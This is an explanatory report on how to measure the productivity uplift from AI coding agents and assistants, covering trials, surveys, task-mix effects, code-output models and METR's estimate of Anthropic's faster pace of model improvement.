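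Not every recent trial reports take-up. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, gave half of 162 freelance administrators an AI agent that suggests changes to a company's login rules. Those with access finished 43% faster at equal accuracy. The paper doesn't report how many used the agent's suggestions, so readers can't calculate a complier effect. The control group could also use other AI tools, so the 43% measures the benefit of this agent over whatever else people had.

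### When use grows faster than output

Data on newer coding agents come mostly from companies that observed adoption without randomly assigning access. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft as it introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that developers run by typing commands. Engineers using either tool in the second week of January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than predicted without it. The prediction was based on the output of engineers who never used the tools.

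The main weakness is that engineers chose whether to adopt the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for existing differences by pretending that adoption had happened in October 2025, and found no effect, which makes a long-standing difference in trends less likely. But an engineer may start using an agent just as a busy coding project begins. The same problem affects their finding that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks without them. Engineers also had older versions of Copilot throughout, so the 24% is a gain over earlier AI tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

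The study gives better evidence on why people start using a tool. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had recently used Copilot CLI, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as when none had. The odds were 82% higher for engineers whose direct manager used it. Similar people tend to work together, so influence may not explain all of this. But if people often try AI because their colleagues do, many who haven't tried it may have as much to gain as those who have. That would be closer to the last column of the earlier table than to the middle one.

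Across many companies, output has grown much more slowly than AI use. *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x*, a post from DX, which sells software for measuring developer productivity, examined a sample drawn from 400 companies between November 2024 and February 2026. AI use rose by 65% on average, while pull requests rose by 9.97%. The post's author, Reock, later revised the increase in pull requests to 7.76%. DX excluded teams that set pull request targets for individual engineers, since such targets might inflate the count.

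The formula for the complier effect divides 7.76% by the change in usage in percentage points, not by the 65% relative increase. A 65% increase could mean that the share of work done with AI rose 13 points, from 20% to 33%, which implies that the effect of use is about 60%, or 26 points, from 40% to 66%, which implies about 30%. DX reports neither the starting level nor how it measured use. It also had no randomized comparison, so hiring, layoffs or a change in the size of pull requests could have moved the total in either direction.

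The measured gain also depends on which stage of the work researchers measure. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Those using both autocomplete and agents that work alongside them increased their coding activity by 140%, and those who also used agents that work alone increased it by 180%. But even without counting agents that work alone, AI users published only 30% more software releases than developers without AI. The researchers attribute the smaller gain in releases to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing and testing. This study is observational too, and developers who adopt several AI tools may have been increasing their output anyway.

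A gap between AI use and output can therefore come from work waiting for review, or from the tiny savings and mistaken beliefs discussed earlier. Usage and output totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Matching the question to the quantity

Heckman and Vytlacil argue that researchers should start from a decision and work out which effect would inform it, instead of estimating a familiar effect and hoping it is relevant. For example, Cui and colleagues note that if a company pays only for actual use of AI, rather than for a license per person, the complier effect may be more relevant than the intention-to-treat effect.

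| Question | Quantity that answers it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Should a firm buy access? | Intention-to-treat effect, compared with the price | Randomize access and let staff choose when to use AI |
| Does AI help where people choose to use it? | Complier effect | Randomize access and record use |
| Should a firm encourage more use? | Marginal effect on the tasks this would add | Randomize encouragement among people with access |
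| Should it require use? | Forced-use uplift, compared with realized uplift | Randomize between required use and free choice |
| How capable is the tool? | Potential uplift on a fixed set of tasks, including those people would decline | Randomize use itself on every task |
| How fast is research going? | Research speedup | Combine researchers' realized uplift over all their work with the effect of computing power |

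## How a changed mix of tasks alters the estimate

Most of the examples so far compare how long a fixed list of tasks takes with and without AI. But people who have AI also change the list, doing more of the tasks that AI speeds up. A developer who rarely charted her test results when each chart took a day might make one every week now that it takes ten minutes. Her measured uplift depends on whether the list dates from before or after she got AI.

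### Three measures of uplift

METR's note on task choice, from May 2026, uses "old tasks" for what someone would do in a typical day without AI, and "new tasks" for what she does when AI is available, including anything she still does by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to that note, define three measures. Let t₀ be the hours a task takes before AI is available and t₁ the hours it takes afterwards. Let x₀ and x₁ be the number of tasks of that type she does before and afterwards. Adding up over all types of task,

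uplift on old tasks = sum of t₀x₀ ÷ sum of t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = sum of t₀x₁ ÷ sum of t₁x₁

uplift in value = value of the new tasks ÷ value of the old tasks

Value is whatever the worker is trying to maximize, such as profit or the number of papers she finishes. If value has no natural unit, uplift in value can instead mean how many times longer she would need to do equally valuable work without AI. The model assumes that no type of task takes longer once AI is available, so the speedup on each type is at least one.

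METR's example is a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests, which take an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. She still spends four hours a day on each type of task, so she now writes eight pull requests a day instead of four.

| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
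|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1.33x |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 1.50x |

To measure uplift in value, METR supposes that the value of her day is the square root of the product of her documents and pull requests. That value rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41x. The tool therefore makes her 33%, 41% or 50% more productive, depending on the measure.

METR's trials probably come closest to measuring uplift on new tasks, because developers submitted work they were planning when most of them already had AI. The tasks that developers withheld would also have been new tasks.

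### Why the measures rise in that order

The engineer's choices show that uplift in value lies between the other two. With AI, her old tasks take six hours, so in a full day she could do a third more of each, or 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests. That would be worth a third more than her old day. She chooses to write 4 documents and 8 pull requests instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much to her, and her uplift in value is at least 1.33x.

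Her new tasks would take 12 hours without AI, so before she had AI, she could have done two thirds of them in a day and produced two thirds of the value she produces now. She preferred to write 4 documents and 4 pull requests instead, so her old day was worth at least two thirds of her new one, and her uplift in value is at most 1.50x.

Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference and have long used it to study inflation. A price index based on last year's shopping basket overstates the rise in the cost of living, because shoppers switch to whatever has become relatively cheap, while an index based on this year's basket understates it. Konüs proved in 1924 that the true change lies between the two. METR's version uses hours instead of prices.

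The measures differ because the engineer shifts her time between tasks. If every pull request needed its own document, she would write 5.33 of each, and all three measures would be 1.33x. If documents and pull requests were interchangeable, she would write 16 pull requests and no documents. Her uplift in value and on new tasks would then both be 2x, while her uplift on old tasks would still be 1.33x.

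The gap also widens as AI's effect becomes more uneven. Suppose AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, while a document still takes one hour. With the same square-root formula for value, the engineer goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to 4 of each.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33x | 1.67x |
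| Uplift in value | 1.41x | 2.24x |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50x | 3.00x |

### When the order fails

The argument depends on the engineer choosing well, and METR warns that the order can reverse for some of the same reasons that can push uplift below one, such as mistaken beliefs about AI. For example, suppose that AI halves the time for pull requests as before, but she wrongly believes it speeds up documents too, and fills her day with 6 documents and 4 pull requests. Her uplift is 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25x, on new tasks and 1.22x in value, both below the 1.33x on her old tasks.

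Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. If extra work is worth less and less, the ratio of values can fall below uplift on old tasks. With a fourth root in place of the square root, the engineer's output would be worth 1.19 times what it was. Measuring value in time avoids this problem, because without AI she would still need 1.41 times as long to match the value of her new day. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, the philosopher Toby Ord criticized Cunningham and Whitfill's assumptions about value. They acknowledged that these were simplifications but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

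### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks can be very large when AI makes a long job short. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saving suggests.

Suppose a worker spends seven hours of her day on ordinary work that AI doesn't affect, and one hour having an agent build a personal app that would have taken her 100 hours by hand. This new mix of tasks would take 107 hours without AI and takes 8 with it, an uplift of 13.4x. Her uplift on her old tasks is 1x. Her choices show only that the app is worth between one hour of ordinary work, which she gave up for it, and 100 hours, which she wasn't willing to spend. If the app is worth two hours of ordinary work, her uplift in value is 1.13x.

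A person's response to earlier tools can narrow this range. Whitfill began building personal apps when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Cursor and Claude Opus 4 had already made apps much faster to build, but not fast enough to be worth Whitfill's effort. If an app would have taken ten hours with those tools, it must have been worth less than ten hours of Whitfill's time, however long it would have taken by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill show this with a demand curve, which plots how many tasks of one type a person does against the time each takes. The gain in value is the area under the curve between the old time and the new one. For a Cadillac task, most of the drop in time adds nothing to this area, because the person does none of the task until the time it takes has fallen almost to its new level.

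Some evidence suggests that people often use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it, including interactive dashboards, extra documentation and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. They used Claude for 59% of their work, so these tasks made up about a sixth of the total.

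Work that only happens because of AI can still be valuable. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in one month, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody had been willing to spend that long on it, so it was worth less than four years of an engineer's time, but it could still have been worth months.

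Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest. App stores show a similar pattern. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the full paper on the GitHub developers from the previous section, also tracks four large software marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience. Many of the new apps may be worth little, although good ones may also need more time to find users.

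### Estimating productivity from Claude conversations

A changing mix of tasks also complicates estimates for the whole economy. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Tamkin and McCrory, used Claude to read 100,000 of its conversations with users. For each one, Claude estimated how long a professional would need to do the work without AI and how long the user had taken with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut that time by 80%. Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and weighted the tasks by time and wages. They calculated that if the whole economy adopted the AI models of the time over ten years, US labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year.

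METR restates this as a total gain of roughly 17%. Claude's users regularly bring it tasks that account for about 11% of US wages, and 0.11 × ln 5 is about 0.18. The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard way to add up productivity gains across an economy. Cunningham and Whitfill explain that using it here assumes that when a task takes 1% less time, people do 1% more of it, so they spend as much time on it as before. The engineer with documents and pull requests does this. She spends half her time on tasks that AI makes twice as fast, and 0.5 × ln 2 is 0.35, the logarithm of her 1.41x uplift in value.

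If the 5x speedup applied to everything in that 11% of work, uplift on old tasks would be 1.10x, uplift in value 1.19x and uplift on new tasks 1.44x. METR doubts that it does, because each O*NET task, such as rewriting material in another language, is a group of tasks, and the 5x comes only from the items in each group that people brought to Claude.

Suppose a translator used to spend ten hours a week on contracts, which AI can't speed up. She now spends nine hours on contracts and one on casual messages, which nobody used to pay her to translate and which Claude makes five times as fast. Her conversations with Claude show a 5x speedup. Applying that figure to all her translation work would imply that AI could cut her old ten-hour week to two hours, but it would save her no time on that work. METR concludes that if people switch enough between tasks within the same group, even a huge speedup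 in the conversations is consistent with a tiny uplift in value.

Windfall Trust is unconvinced by METR's examples of translating a paragraph and writing a memo. It argues that chatbots can do both from start to finish and that O*NET's tasks are already narrow, so there may be little reason to divide them further. That is a fair objection to the examples, but Tamkin and McCrory themselves note that people probably bring Claude the tasks they expect it to help with most. They also couldn't see how long people spent checking or correcting Claude's work after a conversation ended.

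Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 revisited the estimate using a million conversations. The extra growth fell from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year when each speedup was discounted by how often Claude succeeded at the task. Assuming that tasks within an occupation are harder to substitute for each other lowered it to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, and assuming that they are easier to substitute raised it to between 2.2 and 2.6. All versions still apply one speedup to each O*NET task.

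In the same report, Anthropic got 1.8 points by counting only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. If it counted every task that appeared at least 15 times, the extra growth would be about 5 points a year. That version credits every American worker who does a task with the full speedup, even if the task appeared in only 15 conversations. Switching and selection within groups are therefore likely to make the estimate too high, as METR suspects, but the conversations can't show by how much.

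### Inferring researcher uplift from code output

In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate uplift from how much people produce instead of how long their tasks take. Anthropic had reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa asked how much researcher uplift the eightfold figure would imply if each line were as good as before and researchers divided their time well.

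The simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for output that needs more than one input:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output grows by a factor M and other work stays the same, researcher uplift is M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, so an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83x. METR used the same square root to value the engineer's documents and pull requests.

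The estimate depends heavily on the share of time researchers had spent coding. One half is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. The uplift would be 1.87x if the share were 30% and 4.29x if it were 70%. It would fall below 2x if the share were less than a third.

### Why the elasticity of substitution hardly matters

Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily code can replace other research work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If code takes 1% less time to produce relative to other work, researchers increase their ratio of code to other work by σ%. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and extra code is of little use without more of the other work. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and code can more easily replace other work. Cobb-Douglas sets σ to exactly 1, so the division of time never changes.

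Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general function that allows any constant value of σ. If g is coding uplift and U is researcher uplift, then

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M is 8, so each value of σ implies a value for g and U.

| σ | Implied coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
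| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Researcher uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is high, researchers move time into coding, so part of the eightfold increase comes from longer hours of coding and AI's speedup per hour must be smaller. But each bit of speedup is also worth more, because researchers can use code in place of other work. For σ near 1, raising it by one unit changes the logarithm of researcher uplift by about

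β(1 − β) × (−ln M + (ln M)² ÷ 2)

The second bracket is zero when ln M is 2, so M is e², or about 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to this.

The cancellation wouldn't work nearly as well for other increases in code. Applying Kwa's formulas to three values of M gives:

| Increase in code output | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (Anthropic in late 2025) | 1.72x | 1.58x | 1.45x |
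| 8x (spring 2026) | 2.75x | 2.83x | 2.91x |
| 30x (hypothetical) | 3.54x | 5.48x | 8.47x |

If Anthropic's code output keeps growing, estimates from the same method will become less and less precise. Kwa still prefers to start from code output rather than coding uplift, because output reflects how researchers chose to reallocate their time. A coding uplift of 8x would imply a researcher uplift of anywhere from 2.2x to 4.5x over the same range of σ.

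Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to rule out low values of σ. If σ were 0.3, researchers would have to be coding 114 times as fast while spending only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. If σ were zero, code would be useless without matching amounts of other work, and code output could at most double. Kwa concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

Demirer and colleagues estimate a much lower elasticity of 0.25 in their data from GitHub. Their estimate isn't of quite the same quantity, because it measures substitution between code and the human effort needed at the next stage, such as review. But if it applied to Anthropic's researchers, Kwa's formulas would require a coding uplift of about 270x. That would make it more likely that the eightfold figure overstates the amount of useful code, or that researchers are writing more code than is worthwhile. Anthropic reports that human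 code review has become a bottleneck, which is what we would expect if code and review were strong complements.

In the GitHub study, developers who adopted agents that work alongside them wrote 741% more lines of code, but their pull requests rose by 65% and their software releases by only 20%. Releases are a poor measure of research, and one release can contain more than another, but the comparison shows that a large increase in lines of code can come with a much smaller increase in finished work.

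### Code of different importance

AI probably helps more with routine scripts than with code where a mistake could ruin a large experiment. Kwa therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes types, and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if AI makes low-stakes code 27 times as fast to write, it makes high-stakes code 3 times as fast. Kwa treats the two types as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

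| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x |

These figures are all below 2.83x because most of the extra lines are low-stakes code, and research also needs high-stakes code. Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible. The cube root and the elasticity are guesses, and the result is more sensitive to the elasticity than before. When the low-stakes share is 30%, varying the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 changes researcher uplift by up to 17%.

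### Longer code and less useful code

All of these estimates treat a line of code written with AI as equal to a line written before. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI allowed added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use it. Kwa divides the eightfold increase by a central value of 1.83, which Kwa calls "sketchy". That leaves 4.4 times as much code and, in the model with two types of code, a researcher uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

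Models newer than those in the trial could be more or less verbose. Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the total by much more than a factor of two, because Anthropic's code output grew from 2.5 to 8 times its old level after AI was already writing most of the code, and the later models didn't seem much wordier than the earlier ones. But Kwa points out that researchers who produce code too quickly to read it may let it become more bloated.

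Some of the extra code may also have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between tasks in a project, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Counting the lines from these Cadillac tasks as ordinary code overstates uplift in value. The models already account for some of this, because in them each additional line adds less value than the one before.

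Kwa also argues that such code must have some value if people choose sensibly. Most METR staff get a speedup of less than 25x on it. If code would take 25 hours to write by hand and takes one hour with AI, it must be worth at least an hour of ordinary coding, or they wouldn't spend the hour on it. It is therefore worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code that takes equally long to write by hand.

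Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic is a researcher uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, and Kwa thinks the uplift is probably above 2x. The estimate would be higher if AI also helped with other work. For example, a 1.3x speedup on everything except coding would raise the Cobb-Douglas result from 2.83x to 3.22x.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from one metric. Rush argues that if AI makes code 1.5 times as long, and about half of what remains after adjusting for length has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x than to 8x. Under Cobb-Douglas, researcher uplift would then be about 1.6x. Rush also worries more than Kwa about who counts as a contributor in Anthropic's figure, which averages over everyone who has merged code in the past year.

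### Researchers who spend too much time coding

Kwa's estimates and METR's ordering of the three measures both assume that people divide their time to produce the most value. People might instead write more code because it has become more fun or because their employer encourages it. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was making them faster.

For example, suppose AI makes researchers five times as fast at coding, and they raise the share of their time spent on it from 50% to 80%. They now produce eight times as much code. If they chose this split because it was best for research, Kwa's formulas imply that σ is about 1.86 and researcher uplift is 2.9x. But suppose σ is 1 and they are coding more because they enjoy it. Their other work has fallen to 40% of its old level, so their uplift is the square root of 8 × 0.4, or 1.79x. They would have reached 2.24x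 if they had kept spending half their time on other work.

Kwa suggests that Anthropic could narrow down σ by measuring how its researchers divide their time. But coding speed, hours and output would be identical in both versions of this example, so no one could tell from those records alone whether researcher uplift was 2.9x or 1.79x.

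## Measuring uplift when few will work without AI

METR's second trial ran into trouble because many developers wouldn't work without AI. Researchers still need a baseline to estimate uplift, so they have turned to older AI models, estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand, workers' own opinions, and a company's past rate of progress. None of these requires anyone to give up AI, but they measure different kinds of uplift.

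### An older model

In a pilot that METR published in November 2026, every participant had AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud of METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data, run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8x (8 ÷ 4.4).

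People who refuse to work without AI could still take part in this trial, and nobody could hold back their best tasks, because METR chose the task. The design also measures how long each group takes to reach the same result. In METR's second trial, some developers reported that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI. They might write more tests or documentation in one condition.

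The 1.8x is the uplift of one model over another. To get the uplift over no AI, we would need a second number:

uplift of Fable 5 over no AI = uplift of Opus 4.6 over no AI × 1.8

If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast at this task, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 doesn't help at all, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot's results are equally consistent with both.

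Researchers could measure uplift over no AI once, then multiply it by each new model's uplift over the previous model, but the errors would build up. Suppose three successive trials each give a ratio of 1.5x, with a margin of error that extends a factor of 1.3 either way. Their product is 3.4x, with a range from 2.1x to 5.3x. The tasks would also have to stay the same, and a task that was hard for the first model may be trivial for the fourth.

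A ratio comparing two models can fall below 1x even when participants are free not to use AI. Participants with Fable 5 could do any step by hand, but they couldn't go back to Opus 4.6, so the ratio would have been below 1x if Fable 5 had been worse.

The ratio also depends on the target researchers choose. In a hypothetical example, a script initially takes 60 minutes to run. People with the older model cut that to 40 minutes after two hours of work and 30 minutes after eight. People with the newer model reach the same run times after 1.5 and 4.4 hours, so their uplift is 1.33x for the easier target and 1.8x for the harder one. If they then reach 25 minutes, which nobody with the older model manages in eight hours, researchers can't calculate a ratio for that target from the trial.

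METR counted only the time participants spent actively working, so an agent that runs for an hour while the participant does something else adds nothing to the measured time. This suits researchers who have other work to do in the meantime. For someone who just waits, the 1.8x figure could be too high or too low, depending on which model runs longer unattended.

When a study fixes the task, researchers rather than developers choose it. An agent can measure a script's runtime after every change, but much of research has no such score. Fable 5's advantage may therefore be larger on this task than across a researcher's whole week.

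A related design compares people using AI with the same AI working alone. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests tracking the gap between the two over successive models to forecast when AI will fully automate a field. The gap measures what the person adds, so it can shrink while uplift grows. Suppose a task takes eight hours by hand, and an agent can do it from a single prompt. If the prompt takes 15 minutes to write, uplift in human hours is 32x, and if it takes five minutes, uplift is 96x. The finished work is the same in both cases, so by this stage uplift mostly reflects how fast people write prompts.

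### Estimated time by hand

Researchers can also let people work as they normally do and estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. Coding agents make this easier because they keep transcripts of each session. In February 2026, Amy Deng tested the idea on 5,305 transcripts from METR's own technical staff, who were using Claude Code. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, the aim was to estimate an upper bound on productivity gains.

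The main reason to expect an upper bound is that transcripts cover only the tasks people chose to do with AI. In the first section's example, transcripts would show the developer's 2.33x uplift on her two AI tasks, but her realized uplift for the week was 1.67x.

A record of how she spends her time would fix this. If p is the share of her working hours that she spends on tasks with AI, and k is the uplift on those tasks, then

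realized uplift = 1 + p × (k − 1)

She spent half her hours on tasks with AI, which gives 1 + 0.5 × 1.33, or 1.67x. This is still uplift on new tasks, so it includes the full time savings on work she would never have done by hand, even if that work is worth little.

It also depends on the estimates of how long tasks would take by hand. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of transcripts, but a consistent bias doesn't. If the estimates for the developer's AI tasks are 50% too high, her transcripts show 3.5x and her realized uplift appears to be 2.25x. If an agent produces nothing usable and she then writes the code herself, the session saved no time, so an analyst who credits it with the hours the task would have taken by hand will also overstate the gain.

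Another way to measure uplift is to pay a new group to use AI on tasks that people have already been timed doing without it. METR has such times for many of the tasks it uses to measure time horizon. Reusing these times is much cheaper than running the whole experiment, because only the AI-assisted half is left to do. If 50 tasks take ten hours each without AI and one hour each with it, then at $150 an hour the AI-assisted work costs $7,500, while a new group without AI would cost $75,000.

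Comparing a new group's times with AI to an earlier group's times without it gives the uplift over no AI on a fixed set of tasks, and nobody new has to work without AI. But the two groups may differ in speed. If the original group would have taken 1.5 times as long as the new group under the same conditions, the measured uplift will be 1.5 times too high. The old tasks also become less useful as AI improves. Newer models may have been trained on the solutions, and once an agent can do a task alone, timing a person who supervises it shows little about how the two work together.

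### Workers' own estimates

Surveying workers is easier still. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked them how much faster AI made their tasks and, in three ways, how much more value they produced with it. One of the questions on value was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

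The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because people with AI do more of the tasks it speeds up. But answers to the value questions were less consistent than they should have been. One question asked for a fraction of value that was meant to be the reciprocal of the answer in months, and the two differed noticeably. METR also expected higher answers to the question about copies, since two people can't always do as much as one person with twice the time, and it saw no clear sign of this. The wording alone may therefore account for much of the gap between 1.4x and 2x.

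METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent reported 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR's first trial, which was running in March 2025, measured a slowdown to 0.84x. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the trial measured speed rather than value and covered a small group of experienced developers, but the difference is a reason to doubt what people remember.

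According to METR, that trial is the only study that has compared workers' estimates with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. The developers afterwards estimated a speedup of 1.25x, about 1.5 times the measured figure. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, their 3x estimate for speed would become 2x, and their 1.4x to 2x estimates for value would become about 0.9x to 1.3x. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies a year later, to different people using much better tools.

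The survey sample may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and the response rate was far higher among METR's staff and their contacts. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains in value, so if heavy users were also more likely to respond, the medians are too high for technical workers in general.

METR's own employees reported the lowest gains in value of any group. Their estimates may be more accurate because they know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected for that gap, they may have different tasks, or they may be less able to switch to work where AI helps most. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation.

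METR looked closely at seven respondents who gave answers of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and it is confident that both overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents can do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspects that the gain was in quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

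The survey also asked how much pay respondents would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median was 29% of their salary. Someone with an uplift of 1.4x would lose 29% of their output without AI (1 − 1/1.4), so the median fits the lower end of the value estimates if pay tracks output exactly, which it usually doesn't. An employer gets most of the benefit when a salaried worker becomes more productive, so a worker with a large uplift might still pay little to keep the tools. Someone else might pay a lot because AI makes the job more pleasant. METR considers this weak evidence. The answers varied widely, with some people offering more than a month's pay, and METR relied on Claude to estimate salaries from respondents' employers and locations.

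### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic's staff have reported higher numbers in company surveys. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the model's heaviest users on staff reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a LessWrong post by wunan. The post quotes Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that the estimates were inflated. The reported figure for Mythos, a later model, was 4x.

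These figures are not reliable evidence of a trend. METR counted fewer than 20 respondents in the surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the Mythos survey was a Slack poll of 130 people. Even if Anthropic had picked 18 people at random, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest. The selection wasn't random, and heavy users probably gain more than most employees, so the 2x may have been too high for the company as a whole, and typical uplift may have grown faster than the two figures suggest. But if the Slack poll mainly drew people keen to talk about Mythos, the 4x is too high as well.

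Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the 4x literally to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having technical employees who worked without AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post calls this very unlikely.

In the Cobb-Douglas model from the previous section, if researchers spent half their time coding before AI and AI speeds up nothing else, a researcher uplift of 4x requires a coding uplift of 16x. It is more plausible that staff are four times as fast at the particular tasks they now do with AI, and METR suspects that staff take Anthropic's question to be about those tasks.

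METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticized its survey for the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, which matters in a survey of fewer than 20 people. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of other evidence. It recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and in its own survey report it suggested asking managers or productivity researchers about the value their colleagues produce.

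Anthropic doesn't seem to treat the 4x figure as the speedup of its research. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

### A company's past pace

If AI makes a company's researchers more productive, its models should improve faster than before. METR tested this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that interviewed around 15 staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

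The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores had grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew before.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
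| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At 1.9 times the old rate, the company made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. This is a research speedup, so it doesn't mean that each researcher was twice as productive.

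This approach avoids most of the problems that workers' choices caused in the earlier trials, because no one can withhold a task or refuse to join. Staff decide when to use AI, and the pace of progress reflects all those decisions, good and bad. But the approach compares Anthropic with its own past, when staff already had some help from AI, and anything else that changed at the company also affects the result.

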